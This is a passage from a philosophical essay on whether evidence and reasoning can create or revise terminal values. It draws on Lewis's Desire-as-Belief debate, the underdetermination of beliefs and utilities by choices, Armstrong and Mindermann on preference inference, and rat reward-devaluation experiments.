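*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) reconstructs Lewis's own objection, which is more serious. Lewis argues that Price's equation is equivalent to $V(A) = P(G \mid A)$, where $G is a single proposition that something objectively good happens. If $G$ is the same for everyone, rational people who start with the same priors and see the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis calls this view Desire by Necessity and says little against it except that it is the wrong kind of opposition to Hume. He wanted to refute people who think that beliefs fix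 desires but that equally rational and equally informed people may still want different things.

Campbell replies that $G$, the proposition by which an agent measures everything else, could differ from person to person. This is consistent, but it gives Lewis much of what he wants. If two people agree about every fact and every probability and still measure outcomes by different propositions, some further difference between them must explain why. A Humean would say that they want different things.

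Campbell also claims to find a mistake in the original proof. He derives from Desire as Belief that the probability of $\mathring{A}$ always equals the conditional probability of a good outcome given $A$, so learning $A$ could never change the probability of $\mathring{A}$. But if $\mathring{A}$ is an ordinary proposition, true in some definite set of possible outcomes, the colleague's remark can raise its probability without changing that conditional probability. Campbell's result therefore suggests that no such proposition exists. He concedes that Lewis could argue for this from his own earlier work on conditionals, which Campbell considers controversial.

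### Degrees of goodness

Lewis's equation has another defect, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a sailing trip on which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Suppose you give a probability of 0.99 to Ann's survival being good, and you find it about twice as desirable for both to survive as for Ann alone to. Under Desire as Belief, the probability that it would be good for both to survive would have to be about 1.98, but no probability is greater than 1. If you keep the ratio and lower the probabilities, you can be no more confident that Ann's survival would be good than that a coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, you could be no more confident that any one friend's survival would be good than that a die will land on six.

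The trouble is that a probability measures how sure you are that something is good, not how good it is. The economist and philosopher John Broome avoids it in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991). He proposes that a rational person wants things to the extent of their expected goodness:

$$V(A) = \sum_{g} g \times P(G_g \mid A)$$

Here $G_g$ is the proposition that the world is good to degree $g$. Suppose that one survivor makes the world good to degree 1 and two survivors make it good to degree 2, and that Bob has a 10% chance of surviving whether or not Ann does. Then the desirability of Ann's survival is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$, and the desirability of both surviving is 2. You can be certain that each of these would be good and still want the second much more than the first.

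Broome's equation is the formula for expected utility with degrees of goodness in place of utilities, so he thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. Humeans think that people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny this. The equation therefore allows beliefs about goodness to supply the degrees, but it doesn't imply that terminal values are beliefs.

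Even this version is still disputed. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold at once only in trivial cases.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

The contradiction about Neiss depends on $\mathring{A}$ being the same proposition before and after the colleague's remark. Hájek and Pettit point out that it need not be. Some words, such as "I" and "now", refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. If "good" is such a word, then what you believe when you believe that something is good may depend on your own state of mind. When you hear the remark, your probabilities change, but the proposition that "it is good that Neiss got the job" expresses may change too, so the equation can still hold.

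Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, an agent will believe some proposition to exactly that degree, so one can almost always find a proposition that makes the equation true. Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give a principled way to choose it. On one of them, "This is good" means "I approve of this." The well-known difficulty is that two people arguing about whether something is good would not contradict each other, since one reports her approval and the other his disapproval. Hájek and Pettit suggest that they might still have something to argue about if both assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then suggest that one of them had gone wrong.

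Even if this works, it doesn't help show that belief-forming processes produce terminal values. A woman who believes that she approves of kindness has a belief *about* her attitude. She may have formed that belief by noticing how she feels when she sees a kind act, in which case the approval came before the belief.

Hájek and Pettit's other example, the word "right", is more promising. Suppose that an action is right for a person if it has the highest expected goodness according to her own probabilities. When her evidence changes, what is right for her changes too, and a rational person might want to do an action exactly as much as she believes it right in this sense. Piller similarly objects to Lewis that anyone who deliberates by working out which option has the highest expected utility ends up believing that option is best and wanting to take it. If Lewis's proof ruled out every necessary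 connection of this kind, Piller argues, nobody could consciously follow any theory of rational choice, including the one Lewis favored. But such beliefs are about which action is best given what the person already counts as good, so they can explain her instrumental values but not the terminal values those depend on.

### Doubts about Invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson reject a different part of the proof, Invariance. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is often understood as how welcome the news of it would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, though you would be devastated to hear the opposite. Once you are certain of something, its news value is neutral, so learning $A$ changes how desirable $A$ is, which contradicts Invariance.

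This does block the derivation, but it creates a serious problem for Lewis's equation. If desirability is news value and also equals the probability that the sister's survival is good, then the brother in the pneumonia example must become *less* confident that her survival is good once he learns that she has recovered. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numerical scale has shifted, while the ranking of outcomes from better to worse can stay the same. That is a good reply for degrees of goodness, which need a scale, but it is much less convincing for a probability, since the brother can't rescale his confidence in a proposition.

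Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both Invariance and a limited form of Desire as Belief. They describe each possible world by a pair of lists, one of all the plain facts and one of all the truths about what is good, and assume that an agent's probabilities for the two are independent. Learning a plain fact then never changes her beliefs about value, so learning that $A$ is true can't change her belief that $A$ is good, as long as "A is good" is purely a claim about value. The colleague's remark about Neiss creates a connection between fact and value because it mixes them, saying that either a certain fact or a certain value judgment is true.

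But people do hear remarks like that, and John's arrival at the party is evidence for its own goodness even though it is a plain fact. Bradley and List therefore think their thesis is least objectionable when $A$ is a complete description of the facts, which would already include John's mood and how the party went. This case also matters most for terminal values, because a complete outcome has no further consequences for the agent to want it for. An agent could want such an outcome exactly as much as she believed it good.

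The drawback is that no discovery about the plain facts could change that belief. In this model, a man who was unsure whether the happiness of animals is good in itself could learn nothing relevant by watching animals. Anyone who thinks he could must give up the assumption of independence and then, as Bradley and List agree, must also give up either Invariance or Desire as Belief.

### Consequences for the three readings

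The derivation reading is the claim that an agent does not infer a terminal value from other values together with beliefs about means. It would be true whether Lewis was right or wrong. Even if wanting a friend's happiness were believing it good, a man might have inferred that belief from other beliefs about what is good, but he would still not want her happiness as a means.

Desire as Belief would have refuted the origin reading, because it would have made every belief-forming process a source of desires. The theorem removes that threat in the form Lewis stated, but it doesn't show that the origin reading is true. Lewis's equation is about how a rational agent's beliefs and desires match at every moment, while the origin reading is about what causes desires. A long conversation might convince a man that animals' suffering is bad, and the conviction might then cause him to want them not to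 suffer, for their own sake. His desire needn't match his belief in strength, and he might keep the desire after losing the belief.

The theorem comes closest to helping Hume on the revision reading. If every desire were a belief in a fixed proposition, evidence about that proposition would automatically be a ground for changing the desire, and Lewis showed that the connection can't be that simple. But Price's and Broome's versions, if they are consistent, still allow evidence to be a ground for changing a desire. Suppose a collector wonders whether a painting's survival in a sealed vault, where nobody will ever see it, is good in itself. He thinks it equally probable that its survival is good to degree 1 and that it is good to degree 0, so its desirability to him is 0.5. Then he reads an argument that beauty has value without an audience, and he raises the first probability to 0.8. The strength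 of his desire for the painting to survive rises to 0.8, although he expects nothing further to come of its survival.

The collector had a reason to revise something he wants for its own sake, and he did. Throughout, he still wanted whatever is good to the degree that it is good, and no argument about beauty gave him a reason to change that. A defender of the revision reading can say that this was his only real terminal value all along, and that he only changed his mind about what it covers. An opponent can say that he used to care little about unseen paintings and now cares a good deal. Both descriptions are compatible with everything he would do to save the painting.

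## The same choices divided into beliefs and values in different ways

People's choices may not show what they believe, just as the collector's choices don't show what he wants for its own sake. One person may think rain is four times as likely as sun and another may think the two are equally likely, yet they may make all the same choices if their values differ in a way that offsets this. The argument that no cognitive process produces terminal values assumes that an agent's beliefs and values are separate parts of it, but choices alone often don't determine which part is which.

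### Clara and Dora

Clara is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She gives rain and sun a probability of 0.5 each. Having the umbrella is worth 4 to her in rain and 2 in sun, and going without it is worth 0 in rain and 5 in sun:

$$EU(\text{umbrella}) = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{none}) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$$

Dora gives rain a probability of 0.8 and sun 0.2. She also cares less than Clara about what happens in rain and more about what happens in sun. Her utilities are Clara's multiplied by 0.625 in rain and by 2.5 in sun:

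$$EU(\text{umbrella}) = 0.8 \times 2.5 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3 \qquad\qquad EU(\text{none}) = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 12.5 = 2.5$$

The factors are 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2, so they cancel the change in the probabilities. Dora could have any other probabilities above zero, and suitable factors would cancel those too.

Clara and Dora still make the same choices after getting new evidence. Suppose they both see a clear morning sky, which has a probability of 0.2 if it is going to rain and 0.6 if it is going to be sunny. Clara's probability of rain falls to 0.25, and Dora's falls to 4/7, or about 0.57. Taking the umbrella is now worth 2.5 to Clara, and leaving it is worth 3.75. For Dora, taking it is worth about 3.57 and leaving it about 5.36. Both leave the umbrella at home, even though Dora still thinks it will probably rain.

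The reason is clear from the formula for expected utility after evidence $e$, where $s$ runs over the states of the weather:

$$EU(a \mid e) = \frac{1}{P(e)} \sum_{s} P(e \mid s)\,\big[P(s)\,U(a,s)\big]$$

The product in square brackets is the same for both women. They give the clear sky different probabilities, but each woman divides both of her totals by the probability she gives it, which doesn't change which total is larger. As long as they agree about the likelihoods, no evidence about the weather will make them choose differently. Their choices depend on the product of prior and utility, and many pairs of priors and utilities have the same product.

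A bet on the weather would not reveal the difference between Clara and Dora. Given a choice between ten dollars if it rains and ten dollars if it is sunny, both women are indifferent. On a scale where ten dollars is worth 1 to Clara in any weather, it is worth 0.625 to Dora in rain and 2.5 in sun. The first bet is therefore worth $0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$ to Dora, and the second is worth $0.2 \times 2.5 = 0.5$.

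The trick works only if the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world. If we knew that ten dollars was worth the same to Dora in rain as in sun, her indifference would prove that she thought rain and sun equally probable. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives a single probability function from an agent's preferences, requires each outcome to have the same value in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this requirement State Neutrality and shows why it is hard to meet. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather." But Savage also requires the agent to have preferences about every way of assigning outcomes to states, including an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* has a wilder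 example, an act that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

Changing only some of the utilities would alter some of a person's choices. One participant in the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* imagined an agent that likes bananas twice as much as apples and is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. It could equally believe that the chance is 20% and like bananas five times as much as apples. The participant conceded that this could cause inconsistencies elsewhere, and it does if the agent now likes every banana five times as much as an apple. The original agent would value a guaranteed banana at two apples, and the altered one would value it at five. Dora avoids this because her utilities differ from Clara's by the same factor for everything that can happen in a given kind of weather.

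### Two measures in place of beliefs and values

Nesov (2009), in *Bayesian utility*, goes further and writes preferences in a form where probability and utility look alike. He treats an action as the set of possibilities in which the agent takes it. For Clara there are four possibilities, and for simplicity we can count them all as equally probable. Each gets a weight $p$ for its probability and a second weight $q$, which is $p$ times its utility. Nesov calls the second weight "shouldness". The expected utility of an action is the total of its $q$ weights divided by the total of its $p$ weights:

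$$EU(A) = \frac{Q(A)}{P(A)}$$

Only the ratios between weights matter, so whole numbers will do:

| | $p$ | $q$ | New $p$, equal to $p + q$ | New utility, equal to $q$ divided by new $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, rain | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Umbrella, sun | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| No umbrella, rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No umbrella, sun | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |

With the original weights, the umbrella scores 6/2 = 3 and going without it 5/2 = 2.5, as before. Evidence affects both measures in the same way. If Clara learns that it is sunny, she crosses out the two rows with rain and works with the remaining rows. Bayes' rule therefore applies to $q$ as well as to $p$, but the news hasn't changed what Clara wants, since carrying an umbrella in the sun still has utility 2.

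Since $p$ and $q$ behave alike, Nesov can mix them. In the last two columns, the old $q$ is added to $p$. Taking the umbrella now scores 6/8 = 0.75 and going without it scores 5/7, or about 0.71, so Clara still takes it. If she learns that it is sunny, she still leaves it at home. But her beliefs look very different. She used to give rain a probability of 1/2 whatever she did. Now she gives it 5/8 if she takes the umbrella and 1/7 if she doesn't, as if taking it were a sign of rain.

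Abram Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, illustrates this by drawing each event as an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability and whose vertical component is its $q$. The arrow's slope is the event's expected utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle keeps their slopes in the same order, provided that none of them passes the vertical. In his example, a traveler doesn't know which of two worlds she is in and must choose between a left path and a right path. After a 30-degree rotation, the best choice is the same, but going left is now evidence about which world she is in. When a reader asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact, Demski agreed that it was weird but said that it follows from the axioms.

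The axioms are those of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s that if an agent's preferences among propositions meet certain conditions, a probability function and a desirability function represent them. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) write that Bolker's axioms guarantee a representation by the ratio of two measures, which is Nesov's form. But the axioms don't guarantee a unique representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable.

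The exception is an agent whose preferences are unbounded. If some possibilities were bad without limit, adding even a small share of $q$ to $p$ would make some probabilities negative. Subtracting a share would do the same if some possibilities were good without limit.

Preferences still rule out some beliefs. Nesov proves that if three possibilities are equally probable and an agent prefers the first to the second, she must also prefer "the first or the third" to "the second or the third". Suppose a woman would rather win a car than a bicycle, and a bicycle than nothing, but would rather hear "You've won a bicycle or nothing" than "You've won a car or nothing." She can't think the three outcomes are equally probable, and presumably thinks cars are rare prizes. A reader objected that people can't choose between all such sets of possibilities. The reader added that when only a few actions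 are available, an observer may be able to explain any ranking of them under a given prior by adjusting the utilities.

Nesov goes too far in concluding that a prior is as much a part of an agent's preferences as its utility function is. He starts with preferences and works out what can be recovered from them, and a person may have beliefs that can't be recovered this way. Another reader of Demski's post complained that someone who starts with only a ranking has no reason to call one half of the ratio "probability". The philosopher James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right not to derive a unique probability function from preferences. He says that if we want one, we can add conditions on which things the agent believes are more probable than others. That would be enough for Clara and Dora, because Dora believes rain is more likely than sun and Clara doesn't, whatever they do about umbrellas.

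### The wrong values and the wrong way of choosing

Clara and Dora both choose the action with the highest expected utility. Real people often choose badly, which makes their values even harder to infer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. It is a description of the person's values, not a signal that trains the person. The planner covers everything that leads from those values to behavior, including biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's behavior if the planner, applied to the reward function, yields exactly what the person does.

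They assume that an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs what she does anyway. For the brother who gives his sister penicillin, the compatible pairs include these:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
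|---|---|
| His sister's survival | He picks the action with the highest expected utility. |
| His sister's death | He picks the action with the lowest expected utility. |
| Nothing | He gives her penicillin regardless of what he wants. |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation | He does whatever he most wants at that moment. |

The second row is the first with both members reversed. If her death has utility 1 and her survival 0, giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.1 and withholding it 0.7, so a man who always picks the lower number gives it to her. In general, if $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

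$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

Most people would reject the last three rows as absurdly contrived. This is an appeal to Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Running the planner of any compatible pair on its reward function yields the behavior, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior. The pairs in the last two rows need programs only slightly longer than that, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the original.

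A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. It must specify the exact size of each of her biases. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to include an answer to each question about rationality that people answer differently depending on their culture or the order of the questions.

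Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the trivial pairs are close to the minimum length and that the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The proof applies to any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. This condition is needed because one could invent a language in which the right answer is the single symbol 0. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. They only conjecture that a realistic pair is much longer, partly on the grounds that nobody has found a simple method of inferring it. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a loving brother from a murderous one who always acts against his own aims.

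Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's rule that no evaluation follows from facts alone. The comparison is loose, because what the brother wants is a fact about him. The result is closer to ordinary evidence that fits several hypotheses. People routinely infer one another's wants and often agree about them, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. One is that people are usually somewhat good at getting what they want.

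### Finding cats or finding dogs

A computer program answers "yes" or "no" to each picture it receives, and answers "no" to a blurred picture of a cat. It may be looking for cats and have failed to recognize this one, or it may be looking for dogs and have answered correctly.

A natural test is to show the program the same animal in a sharper picture or from another angle. A program looking for cats will probably switch to "yes", while one looking for dogs will keep answering "no". The idea is that better evidence changes beliefs but not values, so whatever changes when the picture improves was a belief.

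This works when mistakes are random, because a random mistake is unlikely to happen twice, but it fails when they are systematic. If the program has learned that cats have fur, it will answer "no" to a hairless cat however sharp the picture is, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it isn't looking for cats. A program that looks for dogs but always mistakes cats for dogs will seem to be looking for cats as long as the tester shows it only cats. The reversed brother also seems to be a loving one. If better evidence shows that penicillin would harm his sister, he stops giving it to her, as a loving brother would.

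The test also assumes part of what is in dispute over the revision reading. An experimenter who counts everything that responds to evidence as a belief will never find a terminal value that changed in response to evidence, because she will classify it as a belief.

### Thermostats, vacuum cleaners and poker

Some systems may not have separate beliefs and values at all. In the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one participant asked where the beliefs are in a weight on a spring. If someone pulls the weight away from its resting position, it returns. The spring's force is the only sign within the system that the weight is out of place, and it also moves the weight back, so nothing makes that force more a belief than a value. Another participant thought that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack the division too, because it would make them more complicated for too little benefit.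 For example, a simple vacuum cleaner that turns whenever its bumper hits something has a rule for turning, but no map of the room that could be wrong and no record of which floors it should clean.

Suppose one thermostat has its dial at 20 degrees and an accurate thermometer, and another has its dial at 17 and a thermometer that reads three degrees too low. Both turn the heating on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, so nobody could tell from their behavior whether a thermostat "wants" 20 degrees and is right about the room, or "wants" 17 and is wrong about it. But anyone who opens the case can read the dial and check the thermometer against a better one. Although "wants" and "is wrong" may be too grand for a thermostat, the dial and the thermometer are separate parts, and a repairman can adjust either without touching the other.

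Armstrong and Mindermann give an example with a person, Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and the better hand wins. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he will. Her action is the same either way, but she would be running a different program in each case. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while in the second, she estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below a half.

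So it seems that someone who could read Alice's program could tell what she wants. This also suggests a reply to the puzzle about Clara and Dora: if each woman has a state in her head that changes with the weather forecast, and its strength is 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other, they have different beliefs even though they never choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leans toward this kind of realism, on the ground that the best explanation of why an agent's preferences fit an expected utility is that beliefs and desires really determine them.

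A program's labels may be misleading. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, reading Alice's program works only if the variable called "probability of winning" represents her probability of winning. If it represented her probability of losing, the program that seemed to describe someone who wants money would describe someone who wants to lose it. A brain has no labels, so an investigator would have to work out what each part represents from what affects it and what it does.

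The thermostat shows how this could be done without assuming that values never respond to evidence. The thermometer's reading is supposed to match the room, while the heating is supposed to bring the room to the temperature set on the dial. These are the two directions of fit that Anscombe's shopper and detective illustrate, and they don't depend on whether the dial ever moves. Some thermostats set their own dials using records of when a family turns the heating up. The setting is then the output of a process that takes in information, but the heating still runs until the room matches it.

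## Animals and people whose wants change with experience

When experience changes what an animal does, the animal may want something different, or it may only have learned more about how to get what it always wanted. We can't observe its wants directly, whereas we could read the new setting on a thermostat that had reset its own dial.

### The dog and the poker

In the discussion of *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, one participant rejected Tyler's claim that animals keep the same values throughout their lives. If someone pokes a dog with a hot poker immediately after it barks, the dog will bark less, and the participant took this to mean that it now values barking less. The participant thought this kind of learning, called operant conditioning, changed values all the time, sometimes for the worse. For example, a dog that gets an electric shock whenever it tries to mate will value mating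 less, although mating does far more for its fitness than avoiding shocks.

Tyler replied that he meant ultimate values, such as food, sex, warmth and freedom from pain. The dog valued freedom from pain all along and has only changed its beliefs, by learning that barking brings the poker.

Tyler's critics doubted that dogs think about causes. Perhaps the poker just weakens the connections to the dog's "barking" neurons, so it takes more provocation to make the dog bark. In that case, nothing in its brain would distinguish "Barking brings pain, which is bad" from "Barking is less good than it used to be." They also argued that a dog barks too quickly to have first weighted utilities by probabilities. Tyler answered that nobody expects to find a utility function by dissecting an animal. He said the model is useful for predicting behavior, and we can predict a lot from knowing that an animal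 likes food and dislikes blows.

But Tyler also said that anyone who finds that an animal's values change often must have separated those values from its beliefs incorrectly. That would make his claim true whatever the dog does.

The two explanations make different predictions, however. Suppose a vet gives the dog a painkiller so strong that the poker no longer hurts, and the dog discovers this when someone pokes it while it is quiet. If the dog had stopped barking because it expected pain, it should bark at the next visitor, but if the poker had weakened its tendency to bark, it should still rarely bark until it has done so a few times without getting hurt. Psychologists have run tests like this on rats since about 1980, using food instead of a poker.

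### When the food goes bad

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others ill after they ate the free food, so that each group came to dislike the food that had preceded its illness. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the others.

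Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Because the lever was empty, the rats couldn't learn directly that pressing it now brought bad food. They had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad. Pressing therefore had instrumental value for these rats, and Tyler's explanation fits them well.

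It fits some other rats badly. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much longer training kept pressing for food they had come to dislike. Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. Later experiments have made it less clear that practice turns a means into a habit, and the amount of practice evidently isn't all that matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. The 13 rats pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of when tested after one training session, but not after six. By contrast, the rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* worked for alcohol for at least 100 sessions and still pressed much less if they had drunk alcohol beforehand. Over that time, this effect weakened in some rats and strengthened in others. *Identification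 of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that, at the start of training, pressed regardless of the food's value.

Rats with a habit may also know that the food is bad. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had learned to associate their food with nausea pressed the lever as often as rats that hadn't, but went to the food tray less. It's hard to say that these rats wanted the food, and they may not have wanted to press the lever either. Perhaps the sight of the lever triggered the movement. When the lever began delivering the food again, one group of these rats did press less.

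### Tasting the food in a new state

Hunger, like illness, can change the value of food. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were full, with the lever delivering no pellets. They confirmed an earlier finding that the rats press less only if they have already eaten those pellets when they weren't hungry. Likewise, a rat that learns to press when full presses harder when hungry only if it has eaten the pellets while hungry.

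Dickinson and Balleine argue in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994) that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing the outcome in that state. They call this incentive learning. A man who has only eaten a certain stew after long days in the snow might order it in August because he hasn't learned how much he wants it in warm weather. He knows what he will be served but overestimates how much he will want it when it comes.

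So a rat's want for pellets when it is full comes partly from a process that takes in information, namely how the pellets tasted the last time it was full. Tyler could say that the rat's ultimate value was a pleasant taste and that it merely learned how pleasant pellets are on a full stomach. The experiments give this some support, because the first pellet the rat ate when full was already less pleasant than one eaten when hungry. The rat's body reacted this way without learning, and the rat then learned to adjust its want for pellets, and its lever pressing, to match.

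Even this learning has limits. In the first two experiments by Dickinson and colleagues, eating the pellets when full made no reliable difference to rats with very long training. It did in the last experiment, after the rats had eaten more pellets while full.

### The lever that meant salt

An experiment with a much nastier taste showed that an animal can want something more in a new state before tasting it in that state, contrary to what these results suggest. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a squirt of sugar water, and nothing followed a third. The squirts came whatever the rats did.

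After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then gave them injections that mimic the hormonal signals of severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, they presented the salt lever without delivering any salt.

The sodium-deficient rats went to the salt lever the first time they saw it. They sniffed, gripped and chewed it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. Up to then, the salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They didn't taste it again until later that day, when they licked their lips. A few days later, when their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction,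 although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day they were deficient.

The experiment used only twelve rats, and Robinson and Berridge point out that the training with sugar may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. But that training wouldn't explain why they ignored the third lever. Older experiments had similar results. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which provides the formula that Robinson and Berridge use, describes rats that had once drunk salt mixed with a bitter or sour liquid. When they later became salt-deprived, they drank the bitter or sour liquid without any salt in it.

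The formula in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* adjusts the value a cue acquired in training to the animal's present state. If we leave out any later events that the cue predicts, it comes to

$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa$$

where $r$ is the learned value and $\kappa$ represents the bodily state. In the state in which the animal learned, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stays as it was. Suppose that the salt lever's learned value is −2 and that salt deficiency raises $\kappa$ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4. The lever is then worth about +2, without any new learning.

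But the change in $\kappa$ must apply to salt in particular. If $\kappa$ were a single number for the whole animal, the same change would have raised the third lever's value from about 0 to 4, making it more attractive than the salt lever. The rat's brain must therefore have kept a record that the salt lever meant salt, and not only that it meant something unpleasant.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude that the rats used a world model, a representation of what exists and how it behaves. On their account, the lever made the rats expect saltiness, and the rats' bodies immediately gave saltiness a new value. Dayan and Berridge admit they find it puzzling that a rat can do this when all its memories of intense saltiness are bad. The *Reward Bases* model offers a simpler explanation, in which the brain learns about several types of reward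 separately and combines them according to the body's needs. If a cue predicts one unit of salt and no sugar, the brain only has to change the weight it gives to salt from, say, −2 to +2.

Dickinson and Balleine propose two processes to explain why rats need to taste food again in the pellet experiments but not in this one. A cue that signals an outcome takes on the value the outcome has in the animal's present state, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. An action performed to get the outcome depends on what the animal has learned about the outcome's value. Robinson and Berridge's lever was a cue, and pressing it had never produced salt.

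People's wants also change when the body changes how pleasant a thing is. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of warmth, which is more pleasant to someone who is cold, and food, which is more pleasant to someone who is hungry. A bodily change can alter what an animal wants without giving it any reason to think it was wrong before. This is compatible with the revision reading, which is only about evidence and reasoning.

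### Values the brain stores

Dayan and Berridge describe two ways of estimating how much something is worth. Suppose that pressing a lever brings food worth 1 with probability 0.9, so the lever is worth 0.9. A model-based agent recomputes this number whenever it needs it, from its world model and the present value of food. A model-free agent stores the number and adjusts it after each press:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

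Here $V$ is the stored value, $r$ is the value of what the agent just received, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which determines how far each experience moves the stored value. If the food becomes worthless and the learning rate is 0.5, the two agents value the lever as follows:

| | Recomputes the value | Stores the value |
|---|---|---|
| When the food has just lost its value | 0 | 0.9 |
| After one more press | 0 | 0.45 |
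| After two | 0 | 0.225 |
| After ten | 0 | 0.0009 |

Adams and Dickinson's rats behaved like the first agent, and rats with a habit behave like the second. Storing values leads to mistakes, but a stored value is available immediately, whereas working out the consequences of an action far into the future takes an enormous amount of calculation. Dayan and Berridge think it makes sense for a brain to have both methods.

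Just after the food loses its value, the second agent seems to want to press the lever for its own sake. It passes the usual test for a terminal value, since it would still press without the consequence that made pressing worthwhile. Its stored number also contains no information about food. Dayan and Berridge write that values of this kind are "free of any content other than value", so the number doesn't represent anything that the agent could be pressing the lever to get.

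But the agent revises the number as though it were an estimate of what pressing the lever will bring. After two presses, the value has fallen by three-quarters. The agent is more like the shopper in Yudkowsky's essay who still feels like getting into the car after an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate. To tell an out-of-date instrumental value from a terminal one, we have to ask whether the want would persist if the agent repeatedly acted on it and the expected consequence didn't follow. The lever's stored value would not persist, so it is instrumental.

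Even a permanent stored value may be only an uncorrected estimate. Suppose the poker has left the dog with a stored value of −0.9 for barking, and the owner then throws the poker away. The value will rise toward 0 only if the dog barks and nothing bad happens, but the dog doesn't bark because the value is so low. It may stay silent for the rest of its life, though silence was never one of its terminal values. The hungry rat's mistake is easier to correct, because the rat discovers it by acting on it.

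A means can also keep some of its value permanently if it becomes rewarding in itself. Suppose the rat enjoys pressing the lever and gets 0.3 from each press even when no food arrives. The stored value now falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.45 and 0.375, and approaches 0.3 instead of 0. The rat would keep pressing indefinitely for no further benefit. The formula can describe this rat but can't explain why the rat began to enjoy pressing.

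### The miser, the sailor and chlorophyll

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill describes how this happens to people. He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and is worth only what it buys. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this want may keep growing as their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill explains this by association, saying that money has accompanied so many pleasures that it has become part of the person's happiness as well as a means to it.

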